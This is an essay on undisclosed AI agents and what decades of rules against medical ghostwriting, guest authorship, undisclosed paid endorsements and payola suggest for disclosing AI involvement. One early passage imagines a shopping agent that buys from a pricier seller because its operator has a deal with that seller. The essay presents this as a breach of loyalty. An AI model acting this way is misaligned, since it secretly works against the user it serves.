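# What Disclosure Rules for Hidden Authorship Teach About Governing Undisclosed AI Agents

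## AI agents, their principals and three older kinds of hidden help

Undisclosed AI delegation means giving an AI system work that other people believe a person did, without telling them. A landlord may have software answer tenants under the landlord's own name, or a company may have it negotiate with suppliers who think they are dealing with a human buyer. People hid who had done or paid for work long before software could do it. Medical journals, advertising regulators and broadcasting regulators have spent decades trying to expose hidden writers, sellers and sponsors. Their experience is a guide to what happens when a law or a profession requires people to disclose help they would rather hide.

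### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself on someone's behalf. To move a patient's dental appointment, for example, an agent can read the patient's calendar, write to the practice, compare the available times and confirm one. A chatbot would draft the email and leave the rest to the patient. Definitions differ on borderline cases. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To be included, a system had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three uses of software tools, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions.

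*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a case from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine and told it to stock the machine, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers and responded to demand, but it sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. At one point it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Improved models with better oversight later did much better in the same offices.

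A principal is the person or organization on whose behalf an agent, human or artificial, acts, such as a homeowner who has an estate agent sell the house. The word comes from the law of agency. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an agent in this sense is someone with the authority to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. Riedl and Desai (2025) add in *AI Agents and the Law* that both sides must consent to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software gives no such consent, and Riedl and Desai warn against treating it as the equal of a human agent.

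The third party does carry over to AI agents. Riedl and Desai observe that computer scientists usually think about two parties, the program and its user, while agency law has always had to deal with a third, the seller or supplier on the other side of the transaction. Someone typing to a chatbot generally knows what it is, and nobody else is involved. An agent that writes, books and buys for its user deals with people who never chose to use it and may not know it is there.

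The European Union's AI Act supplies two more terms, provider and deployer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, so a software firm that sells a telephone assistant to dental practices under its own brand is a provider. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for purely personal purposes, so a practice that puts the assistant on its telephone line is a deployer. Employees who follow their employer's instructions, such as the receptionist who switches the assistant on, do not count as separate deployers. An organization that builds an assistant for its own use is both provider and deployer. The distinction matters in practice because, as Staufer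 and colleagues found, the platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave it to those businesses to tell people that they are dealing with AI.

The principal is often also the deployer, but not always. A traveller whose agent books a hotel room for a holiday is the agent's principal but not a deployer, because the use is personal. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the advertising agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer either, even though the advertisement sells its goods.

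### Three facts that can stay hidden

A person who receives a letter, an offer or a booking from an AI agent may not know that a machine did the work, whom it acted for, or how much a person checked. Any one of these facts can be hidden while the others are known.

Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks a shopping agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user knows that a machine did the shopping, but not that it was also acting for someone else. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty under agency law.

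The position is often reversed when a company's help desk replies. The customer knows which company is answering but may not know that software wrote the answer. A news site may also announce that AI drafted an article and an editor reviewed it, when the editor only looked for typing errors. For published text of this kind, the European Commission counts human review only if someone who knows the subject deliberately examines the substance, including the facts. A spellcheck or a cursory approval does not qualify. The amount of checking is the hardest of the three facts to put on a label because it can fall anywhere between these two levels, whereas a principal has a name and whether a machine was involved is roughly a yes-or-no matter.

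A remedy for one kind of ignorance may therefore do nothing for another. EU law requires providers to put machine-readable marks on much AI-generated content, but the Commission notes that these marks concern how the content was made, not who created it. Even with a perfect watermark, the recipient would not know who the principal is. For this reason, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents should identify both themselves and their principals to the online platforms they use. A platform cannot respect a user's choice to delegate if it does not know whose agent it is dealing with.

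### Anonymity, confidentiality and ordinary help

Concealment differs from anonymity because it involves a false belief. The other side thinks that a person wrote the letter, or that the reviewer has no tie to the seller, and someone who knows better lets the belief stand. Anonymity doesn't require a false belief, because the reader of an unsigned editorial can see that the name is missing. Wager (2007), in *Authors, Ghosts, Damned Lies, and Statisticians*, recalls that the earliest peer-reviewed papers, in the late 17th century, were generally anonymous but carried the name of the sponsor, usually the church or the king. Readers knew who had paid and could see that the author's name was missing, whereas Wager writes that readers today want to know both who paid and who did the work.

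Confidentiality is a duty to keep information from outsiders, usually under a rule that the people affected know about. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, treats submitted manuscripts as privileged communications. Its *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* therefore tells reviewers not to upload manuscripts, without the authors' permission, to AI systems that cannot guarantee secrecy. Similarly, a bidder at an auction can say that the bid is for a client who prefers not to be named. The seller then knows that a principal exists and can decide whether to go on without the name, which the seller cannot do if the bidder pretends to be the buyer.

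Nobody expects people to credit ordinary help, such as a dictionary used to write a letter. The ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* does not treat someone as an author for proofreading or language editing alone. It regards AI spellchecking as generally acceptable, while the acceptability of using AI to generate content depends on the context. For its marking rule, the European Commission similarly counts grammar correction and light polishing as standard editing, but not summaries or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning.

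Whether AI help is acceptable is a separate question from whether it should be disclosed, and here the two bodies differ. The ICMJE wants authors to report AI writing assistance in the acknowledgments even when the help was unobjectionable. The Commission lets AI translation go unlabeled, though human translators often get a credit.

### Why a name matters

People can use the name on a text or an action to work out whom to question, how far to trust it and whom to hold liable. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) similarly describes accountability as what makes the use of authority "attributable, reviewable, and consequential" for the person who uses it.

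The ICMJE says the byline of a scientific paper identifies who is directly responsible for the manuscript. The corresponding author should remain available after publication to respond to criticism, and every author should be able to say which colleague is responsible for which part. A reader who questions a table therefore knows whom to write to. If the byline omits the person who made the table, the question goes to someone who may not know the answer.

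Readers also rely on a name as a substitute for things they cannot check. DeBardeleben points out that confidence in a physician is partly confidence in the profession and the hospital, which can investigate a bad decision and limit what the physician may do afterwards. The physician knows this while deciding, whereas an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect. Engineers can retrain it or shut it down after a mistake, which may well prevent the next one, but the system had nothing at stake when it acted. A human name on its work therefore encourages readers to rely on a pressure that was absent, unless the named person actually checked the work. DeBardeleben grants that many AI systems will outperform many people, so even unchecked work may be better than readers suppose, but the name would still mislead them into thinking that someone with a reputation to protect had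 checked it.

The liability rules in agency law give human agents a good reason to disclose their principals. As Riedl and Desai explain, when an agent names the principal and stays within the authority given, the contract binds the principal and the third party but not the agent. An agent who keeps the principal hidden can be sued for payment, because the agent is the only party the seller knows.

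That reason does not apply to software, since no court can fine a program or send it to prison. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody turns up and no bank or card company has guaranteed the booking, the restaurant can pursue only the bot's developer, if it can find out who that is. Even a likely principal may dispute liability. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, principals who want to escape liability typically argue that the agent was never theirs or that it exceeded its authority, and the first argument is easier to make when no record connects the principal to the agent. The ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship on the similar ground that they cannot be responsible for the work.

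### Three older kinds of hidden help

In medical publishing, a ghost author contributes substantially to a text but is not named on it, and a guest author is named but did too little of the work to deserve it. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* recounts how, between 1998 and 2005, the drug company Wyeth had a firm called DesignWrite outline and draft articles that prominent physicians would then sign. Journal readers assumed that the named academics had done the work, as the *PLoS Medicine* editors wrote in *Ghostwriting* (2009). The physicians gained publications, on which academic careers depend, and Wyeth gained respectable-looking support for its hormone therapy. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, found that Wyeth used such articles to play down the risk of breast cancer.

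Paid endorsement hides a tie between the person who praises a product and the company that sells it. A parent recommends a pushchair online without mentioning that the manufacturer gave it to them for free. Shoppers take the praise for an independent opinion, and the manufacturer gains sales. Under American advertising law, such a tie is a "material connection" if it could change how much weight the audience gives the endorsement.

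Undisclosed broadcast sponsorship hides a payment for what goes on air. In the best-known American cases, record companies secretly paid disc jockeys to play their records, a practice known as payola. The companies gained airtime that did not sound like advertising. Listeners thought the disc jockeys had chosen the records themselves, and station owners sometimes did not know about the payments either. The American remedy is sponsorship identification, which requires broadcasters to announce that someone paid for the material and who it was.

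Endorsers and disc jockeys were mostly who they seemed to be, but they hid who they were working for. Ghostwriting also hid who had done the work, and guest authorship hid how little the named person had contributed. Nobody in these cases had to ask whether the hidden worker was human.

### The insurer and "Maria"

In an invented example, an insurer uses an AI agent to answer complaints. Every day the agent drafts 400 replies and signs them "Maria". An employee named Maria approves all 400 in one hour, or nine seconds each. Adults read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so Maria has time to read about 36 words of each reply, which is the greeting and a sentence or two, and no time to open the customer's file.

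The insurer is the agent's principal and deployer. The software company that sold the insurer the agent is the provider. Maria, as an employee, is none of these. Mistakes about who is speaking can be harmful here, and the European Commission lists both insurance and complaints handling among the settings where people are at higher risk of being misled.

The customer knows that the reply was sent on behalf of the company that issued the policy, but not that a machine wrote it or that a person checked it for nine seconds. If the insurer added the line "drafted with AI and reviewed by our staff", the customer would learn about the machine but would probably have a less accurate idea than before of how carefully the reply was checked.

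The signature is not strictly false, because Maria exists and did approve the letter. In medical publishing terms, the agent is the ghost author and Maria is the guest author. The customer can probably still hold the insurer to what the letter promises, since agency law lets outsiders rely on signs of authority such as a job title or an email signature. But if the customer phones and asks for Maria, she will not be able to say why the complaint failed. The customer may also drop a good claim without calling, believing that a person looked into it and found nothing.

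## Ghost authors and guest authors in medicine

Maria approves the insurer's letters, but a medical journal would not consider her their author for approval alone. Journals treat authorship as a claim of responsibility as well as credit, and the ICMJE has published guidance on who qualifies as an author since 1985. Drug companies found ways to satisfy the rules while hiding their own role, and journals, universities and courts have been slow to respond.

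### Who counts as an author

Under the ICMJE's current criteria, an author must do all of the following:

- contribute substantially to designing the study, or to collecting, analyzing or interpreting its data
- write the paper, or revise its intellectual content critically
- approve the final version
- accept accountability for the whole paper, including any later question about its accuracy or integrity

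In 2011 the list still ended with final approval, and the ICMJE added accountability later.

Because an author must meet every condition, someone can do most of the work on a paper and still not qualify. Suppose a company designs a drug trial, analyzes the results and hires a writer to turn them into a paper. A professor helps to interpret the data, suggests changes to the draft and gives final approval. The professor qualifies as an author. The writer, who composed every sentence but had no part in the trial, does not. The company's scientists do not qualify either if they leave final approval to the professor. Matheson (2011), in *How Industry Uses the ICMJE Guidelines to Manipulate Authorship*, called the requirement to meet every condition a "triple lock". Matheson had been a medical writer for 15 years and reported that companies widely left final approval to academics. Any rule that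 excuses AI-written text once a person has approved it could be exploited in the same way.

The ICMJE holds that writing assistance alone does not qualify someone for authorship, so it wants authors to thank the writer in the acknowledgments. Two other editors' associations went further and defined ghostwriting to exclude any paper that mentions the writer somewhere. Matheson points out that companies can therefore condemn ghostwriting while publishing their own text under a professor's name. Some writers have accepted the arrangement too. In *Medical Ghost-Writing*, Langdon-Neuner (2008) recalls workshops at which medical writers believed they had met the first two conditions for authorship but insisted that they could not be authors because somebody else approved the final version.

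An acknowledgment can be true and still tell readers little. Langdon-Neuner describes a review in *Neuropsychopharmacology* whose authors thanked a writer for "editorial support in developing early drafts" and mentioned a grant from the company Cyberonics. The news section of *Science* criticized them for not saying that Cyberonics had paid the writer. Readers could easily have taken "editorial support" to mean language polishing, which is generally accepted.

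Under the current criteria, anyone who meets the first condition should get the chance to work on and approve the manuscript, so a research team should not shut out a colleague and then call that colleague unqualified. This safeguard helps a statistician who analyzed the trial, but not a writer who joined after the trial ended. *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* (Matheson, 2016) found that the ICMJE still accepted manuscripts produced by commercial editorial teams. In the earlier article, Matheson proposed putting the company and its writers on the byline, printing the name of the promoted drug beneath it, and having a company lawyer sign a statement of who planned and wrote the paper.

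### From marketing plan to journal article

The fullest record of how companies produce ghostwritten articles comes from litigation over Wyeth's hormone therapy. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims over breast cancer that they linked to Prempro, a drug combining estrogens with a progestin, and the litigation turned up some 1,500 revealing documents. A federal judge agreed in July 2009 to make them public at the request of *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times*, as the journal's editors recount in *Ghostwriting*. Fugh-Berman, who had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, used them to reconstruct how the articles were produced. The documents are strong evidence of what Wyeth and DesignWrite did because they include plans, price lists and emails whose writers probably did not expect outsiders to read them. They do not show how many other companies worked the same way.

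The process began in 1997, when DesignWrite drew up a publication program for Wyeth's hormone products. The program set out the messages to convey and the kinds of articles to use, from full reviews to letters and case reports. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings on strategy and draft outlines. In 2002, Wyeth's managers asked for at least one positive study a month.

The planners could decide a paper's message before it had an author. At a meeting in 2000, they suggested John Eden as author for a paper questioning whether progestins cause breast cancer, and the ghostwriter was told to explain why they might not. The article appeared under Eden's name in 2003, a year after a large randomized trial had shown that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer.

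DesignWrite usually wrote the first draft and sent it to Wyeth. It worked the company's comments into a second draft, and the approved version went to the academic who was to sign it. DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials, and $20,000, later $25,000, for each review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the academics were paid for signing.

Wyeth sometimes recruited guest authors late. In November 2003, a DesignWrite writer thanked colleagues at Wyeth and another firm for approving a set of manuscripts, but added that one manuscript could not move forward because nobody had told her who its authors would be.

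The academics differed in how much they did, and some simply signed off on the papers. Sandra Leiblum was to co-author a paper on menopause and sexuality. A DesignWrite supervisor told her that she would have complete editorial control and that the firm's staff would act as her postdocs, the junior researchers who do much of a professor's work. Leiblum wrote back to ask whether this made her more of an editor than a writer. She found many factual errors in the material and agreed to sign only after DesignWrite had made the numerous changes she asked for. Another author tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a coauthor.

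Authors could generally change anything that did not affect the marketing message. When one wanted to shorten a paper on early bone loss, the planners agreed, as long as the paper still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective way to prevent it.

DesignWrite then helped submit the articles and wrote replies to the journals' reviewers. One reviewer objected to a passage that denied a definitive causal link between estrogen therapy and breast cancer, and the ghostwriter replied that the suggested revision was not justified. The reviewer presumably believed the reply came from an independent academic, but it came from the manufacturer's contractor, which was defending the manufacturer's message.

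In 2001 Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for an expert meeting on breast health, a journal supplement based on it and the supplement's accreditation as continuing education for doctors. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians, with a note that Wyeth had supported it through an unrestricted educational grant and that the opinions were the authors' own. Readers could see that Wyeth had paid, but not that its contractor DesignWrite, which received $25,000 per article, had drafted the articles.

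### How common hidden authorship is

A successful ghost author leaves no trace in the published paper, so researchers have to look for evidence elsewhere. Some have compared papers with earlier documents and others have asked authors to admit to ghost authorship, with very different results.

*Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) examined 44 company-initiated trials that Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. The researchers compared each trial's protocol, the plan written before it starts, with the published report. They counted a ghost author if someone had written the protocol, analyzed the data or written the manuscript but appeared nowhere in the report. They found evidence of this in 33 trials (75%). The figure rose to 40 trials (91%) when they also counted people who were thanked in the report but should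 have been named as authors.

In 31 trials the ghosts that Gøtzsche and colleagues identified were statisticians. The 75% figure is therefore mainly a finding about company statisticians and provides little evidence about hired writers, whom the protocols never mentioned. Omitting a statistician matters because the analysis strongly influences a paper's conclusions, but it is a different kind of concealment from DesignWrite's. The sample is also old, with reports published between 1997 and 2002, and small. With 44 trials, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 87%. However, Gøtzsche and colleagues thought they had probably missed some ghosts, because they had little information about anyone except the statisticians.

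Surveys produce much lower figures. One published in *JAMA* in 1998 covered 809 articles from medical journals. *Transgression in scientific communication* (Kotur, 2010) reports that 19% of them had guest authors, 11% had ghost authors and 2% had both. A repeat survey covered articles published in 2008 in six leading journals. According to *Ghost guardians* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2011), ghost authorship had fallen from 11.5% to 7.9%, but guest authorship had fallen only slightly, from 19.3% to 17.6%. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012) notes that the share of articles with either problem fell from 29.1% to 21.0%.

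The fall in ghost authorship may be real, since the second survey was an update of the first. But surveys of this type do not count a writer thanked in the acknowledgments as a ghost. Matheson believed that companies were replacing crude ghostwriting with such small-print credits, and some of the decline could reflect that change.

Estimates of guest authorship depend at least as much on how researchers ask the question as on whom they ask. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 19 surveys about guest authors on a particular paper. When the surveys simply asked whether a coauthor had done too little, 26% of respondents said yes. When the question referred to the ICMJE criteria, 18% did. When the surveys asked what each coauthor had done, and the researchers checked the answers against the criteria,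 the figure was 51%.

The gap can arise when a department head has obtained the money for a study and done nothing else. Colleagues may sincerely think that this deserves a place on the byline, but under the ICMJE criteria it does not. If a survey asks for their opinion, they report no guest author, even though a list of each author's tasks would reveal one. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rated their confidence in every result as low or critically low, and in all but two of the surveys, fewer than half of the people approached replied.

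Even published lists of contributions depend on how a journal collects them. *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* compared such lists at three leading journals and found guest authors in 60% of articles in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 21% in the *BMJ* and 4% in *JAMA*. The journals' different policies are a more likely explanation than differences in researchers' behavior, because authors who know what a form requires can describe their work to match.

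Court files can reveal a coordinated publication campaign. Langdon-Neuner describes a list from a communications agency that worked for Pfizer, the maker of the antidepressant sertraline. It contained 85 articles, some complete except for the author's name, which was "to be determined". The agency's writers had written 55 of the 85, but only two of the 85 declared any writing assistance. All 85 reported favorable results, compared with 18 of 41 other articles on the drug. The difference shows how far a coordinated set of articles can depart from the rest of the literature, but it does not prove that the writers distorted anything, since a company may choose to publicize its best results.

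### Study 329

Study 329 tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in adolescents. In July 2001, its 22 authors, led by the psychiatrist Martin Keller, concluded in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* that the drug was safe and effective at ages 12 to 18. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* reports that critics alleged a ghostwriter had produced the paper, which the authors deny, and that at least 10 of the 22 had contributed nothing substantial. In 2015, researchers reanalyzed the trial and found the drug "ineffective and unsafe" for this age group.

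The journal attached no warning to the paper until September 30, 2025, when it published an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while editors investigate. The journal wrote that people had raised concerns without specifying them, and Peter Doshi, a senior editor at the *BMJ*, called the notice "devoid of detail".

Seven weeks earlier, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil, had sued the academy that owns the journal and its publisher, Elsevier. He argued that they were breaking the District of Columbia's consumer protection law by selling a fraudulent article, and asked the court to order a retraction. He and Jon Jureidini, a coauthor of the reanalysis, believe the suit prompted the notice. The journal would not say why it had acted then.

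On March 24, 2026, Judge Robert Okun dismissed the suit, *Murgatroyd v. American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* (Superior Court of the District of Columbia, 2026), for lack of standing, the right to bring a case. The law allows people to sue over consumer goods they bought to test, but Murgatroyd had bought the article to use in a book. The judge also doubted that the article was a consumer good, since the product a consumer would use is Paxil. The ruling therefore did not decide who wrote the paper or whether it was fraudulent. Murgatroyd may file again with a revised legal argument. The journal had still not finished its review when Retraction Watch reported the ruling in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

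### The glyphosate review

In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The review, signed by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. None of the three worked for the manufacturer, Monsanto. In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed glyphosate for their cancer made Monsanto's internal emails public. In one email, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

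The journal took no action for eight years. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that nobody had raised the matter with him. Other editors had evidently heard, because three other glyphosate papers co-authored by Williams received corrections and expressions of concern in 2018. Meanwhile, researchers and officials kept citing the review, which was among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate.

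In July 2025 two scholars who had traced the review's influence, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked the editors to retract it. The editors finished their investigation in a month and retracted the review in late 2025. The case was evidently not hard to decide, but for eight years nobody had been responsible for sending the court evidence to the journal.

Van den Berg retracted the review mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped write it without being credited as authors. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* reports that, in the retraction notice, he also criticized the authors for relying solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignoring others that were available. He added that Monsanto might have paid some of the authors without disclosure.

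Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the review had acknowledged Monsanto's involvement appropriately. The review thanked Monsanto's scientists for discussions and for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments", and named key personnel who gave scientific support. A careful reader could have learned from this that Monsanto had helped, but not that its employees had written the text, which the email implies they did. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, looked into the matter in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers. Kroes and Munro were dead by the time of the retraction, and Williams did not answer van den Berg's inquiry.

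The retraction does not settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to be. Partly for this reason, some scientists want the review reinstated. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), 66 researchers wrote an editorial asking the journal to reverse the retraction, arguing that nobody had shown a scientific weakness that justified it. By June 2026, a journal had provisionally accepted the editorial, and van den Berg had refused to reverse the retraction.

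The 66 researchers are right that a hidden author can write a sound paper. Their argument is weaker for a review than for a mathematics paper, which readers can check line by line. A review consists largely of judgments about which studies to trust, and readers accept those judgments partly because of who made them.

As of June 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis was still investigating two more papers that support the safety of glyphosate, one from 2013 by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and one from 2015 led by Helmut Greim. In the email, the Monsanto employee had named these scientists as possible signers of the proposed new paper. Kirkland denies any ghostwriting, and a coauthor of the 2015 paper stands by its integrity. Bayer called the allegations "absurd" and pointed out that the 2015 paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as a coauthor. The email is weaker evidence against these two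 papers than against the 2000 review, because the employee was only suggesting these scientists for a new paper but was recalling the earlier scientists' role in a published one.

### Journals and universities as enforcers

The ICMJE lets authors decide who qualifies for authorship and tells editors not to arbitrate. If the authors cannot agree, their institution should investigate. This works when colleagues disagree, but in ghostwriting everyone who knows the facts is content with the byline.

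Editors could ask outright whether someone ghostwrote an article. General authorship policies miss ghostwriting unless journals do this, according to the researcher Lisa Bero, quoted in Inside Higher Ed. Editors could also check the properties of a submitted Word file, which may show who created it. Langdon-Neuner mentions this check, but also describes a writer whose client told them to replace the names of company employees in the file properties with those of the official authors.

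Journals have financial reasons not to investigate ghostwriting closely. Drug companies buy advertisements in them, and Investigative Reporting Workshop's *What's in a name?* cites a study in which industry-funded articles were more likely to bring lucrative orders for reprints. In 2009 the *PLoS Medicine* editors called for journals to retract every article with proven ghostwriting, ban authors who had concealed it and report them to their institutions. Journals remained far from that policy, as the histories of Study 329 and the glyphosate review show.

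Universities did little better. In *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, Stern and Lemmens (2011) found no public sanction against any of the established academics linked to ghostwritten papers. These academics often brought in grants and prestige, and it was often unclear how much they had contributed to the papers. A university that punished a professor for signing a company's draft might also have to explain why it let laboratory directors sign their junior colleagues' papers. Medical licensing boards rarely looked into such cases and imposed no serious penalties when they did.

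### Guest authorship as fraud

Stern and Lemmens proposed that courts treat guest authorship as fraud. Fraud requires a knowingly false statement, made to obtain something of value, that causes harm. Many journals make authors sign a form declaring that they meet the ICMJE criteria. A guest author who signs it makes a false statement and gains a publication. The journal prints an article it would otherwise have rejected, and its subscribers pay for something other than what they were promised.

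Readers could then sue together under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), an American law that triples damages for certain patterns of fraud. Two ghostwritten articles for the same product within ten years might form a pattern. Stern and Lemmens imagine a journal that costs $100 a year and prints 100 articles, so each subscriber loses $1 on a fraudulent one. With 20,000 subscribers, the loss would be $20,000, or $60,000 after tripling.

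Bosch and colleagues support the theory but doubt that any law firm would take on so large and novel a case for such small sums. They would rather have injured patients who are already suing the manufacturer add guest authors as defendants, arguing that the patients' doctors relied on a false article. This would add little cost and could bring large damages. In 2012, however, they knew of no case with a guest author as a defendant.

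Proof would also be difficult. A guest author who had made a few changes could claim to have revised the paper critically, and the ICMJE's words "substantial" and "critically" are open to interpretation. Leiblum, who insisted on numerous corrections, would have had a respectable defense. A plaintiff would have the strongest case against a guest who had barely read the paper, but would usually need the company's files to prove it.

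Stern and Lemmens's second proposal was aimed at companies that rely on ghostwritten articles in court. They based it on a dispute over a patent for a way of molding glass, which the Hartford-Empire company was seeking in 1926. The Patent Office was skeptical, so Hartford's employees wrote an article praising the method and persuaded the president of a glassworkers' union to sign it. Hartford won the patent and later sued a competitor, Hazel-Atlas, for infringing it. An appeals court quoted the article when it ruled for Hartford.

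The truth emerged years later, when Hartford had to disclose its files in another case. In 1944 the US Supreme Court threw out the earlier judgment because it had been obtained by fraud on the court. Hartford argued that the article's claims were true, much as defenders of the glyphosate review do now. The Court answered that "truth needs no disguise" and that Hartford should have presented the article as its own brief. The ruling applies to deceiving a court, not to publishing in a journal, but companies would have less reason to commission ghostwritten articles if they could no longer safely cite them in litigation.

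### What the drug settlements punished

The largest payments came from cases about drug marketing. In 2004 Pfizer pleaded guilty and paid $430 million because its Warner-Lambert unit had promoted Neurontin, an epilepsy drug, for unapproved uses. The lawsuit that led to the settlement also alleged that doctors had been paid to put their names on ghostwritten articles as part of the campaign. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting its drug Paxil for adolescents. The government also alleged that the company had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article, the report of Study 329.

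These cases overcame secrecy partly by rewarding people who broke it. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, an insider who sues on the government's behalf can keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 25%. The whistleblower in the Neurontin case received $24.6 million. No journal or university offered ghostwriters a comparable reward for coming forward.

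But the offense was illegal promotion, and the articles mattered as a means of promotion. A company that secretly wrote accurate praise of a drug for an approved use would probably not have faced the same charges. The companies paid, while the academics on the bylines kept their publications. The report of Study 329 stayed in its journal for another 13 years without a warning to readers.

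## Material connections in paid endorsements

American advertising law deals with concealment more directly than the drug settlements did. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, can treat a hidden tie between a seller and a person who praises its product as deceptive, even if the praise is sincere.

### A connection the audience does not expect

The FTC's endorsement guides (16 CFR 255.5) call for disclosure of an endorser's connection to the seller if it "might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement" and the audience does not reasonably expect it. The FTC therefore has to show that a connection exists, that it could change how much people trust the endorsement, and that enough of the audience is unaware of it.

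Almost any benefit can be a material connection. The FTC lists money, family ties, free or discounted products, early access to a product and the chance of winning a prize or appearing on television. A benefit can count even if the seller didn't ask for praise in return. Some benefits are too small to matter, but the FTC declined to give an example because what counts as too small depends so much on the facts.

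Suppose a film star earns $1 million for praising the taste of a food in a television commercial. The payment is a connection that could affect what the star says, but viewers expect stars to take money for commercials, so nobody has to disclose it. The same is true if the star earns a royalty on every sale. But viewers expect a doctor who recommends an anti-snoring product in a commercial to receive a reasonable fee, not a percentage of sales. If the doctor does receive a percentage, the commercial has to disclose that.

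In another of the FTC's examples, a tennis player tells a talk-show host that laser eye surgery at a named clinic improved the player's game. Viewers may not expect that the clinic pays the player to speak about the surgery, so the player must disclose the contract during the interview. A line in the closing credits comes too late. If the player posts about the clinic on social media instead, the player must disclose the connection even if the only benefit was a free operation. But the player can wear a sponsor's clothes on the show without mentioning the sponsor, because wearing them makes no claim about them.

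Whether a reviewer must disclose a free sample depends on how the reviewer got it. A shop may give a coupon for a free bag of a new dog food to everyone who buys the maker's existing brand. A customer who then praises the new food online does not have to disclose the coupon, because the maker did not ask for a review and the customer had no reason to think it expected one. If the customer gets the same bag through a program whose members agree to review free products, the review counts as an endorsement. Praise from a woodworker also counts if a manufacturer sent the woodworker an expensive lathe in the hope of a mention. The woodworker has to disclose the gift if a significant minority of viewers are unaware of it.

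The phrase "significant minority" comes from the FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), which attaches no percentage to it. The FTC acknowledged that it might sometimes have to test what an audience believes. One commenter wanted endorsers to disclose every connection, expected or not. The FTC replied that it could not require this because its authority comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and failing to disclose a connection the audience already expects does not deceive anyone.

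The duty to disclose can therefore shrink as a practice becomes familiar. The FTC accepts that all the followers of some well-known influencers may assume that every recommendation is paid for. It is more cautious about general knowledge of an industry. Many video game players know that reviewers get games early, but they cannot infer from this whether a particular reviewer received early access or a large payment.

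### How the guides changed

The FTC first proposed the guides in December 1972. In 1975 it adopted the definitions and the sections on experts and organizations, but sought further comment on the rest. It finalized the section on material connections in January 1980, along with sections on general principles and consumer endorsements.

The guides then changed little for almost thirty years. When the FTC began a review in 2007, one example still involved an electric typewriter. By then, companies were paying for word of mouth as well as commercials. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2008) recounts that the Word of Mouth Marketing Association objected to applying the same standard to traditional advertisements, which marketers control, and to what one consumer tells another, which they don't. The FTC kept the single standard and proposed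 examples to show how it applied to new media.

The FTC also proposed to state explicitly that both advertisers and endorsers can be liable. It had brought cases against celebrity endorsers as early as the 1970s, so this was not new law. The law firm Proskauer reported that the revision took effect on December 1, 2009. According to the Federal Register (2009), the only addition to the definition of an endorsement since 1980 was a phrase clarifying that a message can be an endorsement even when the endorser and the advertiser hold identical views. An influencer who loves a product can therefore still be an endorser.

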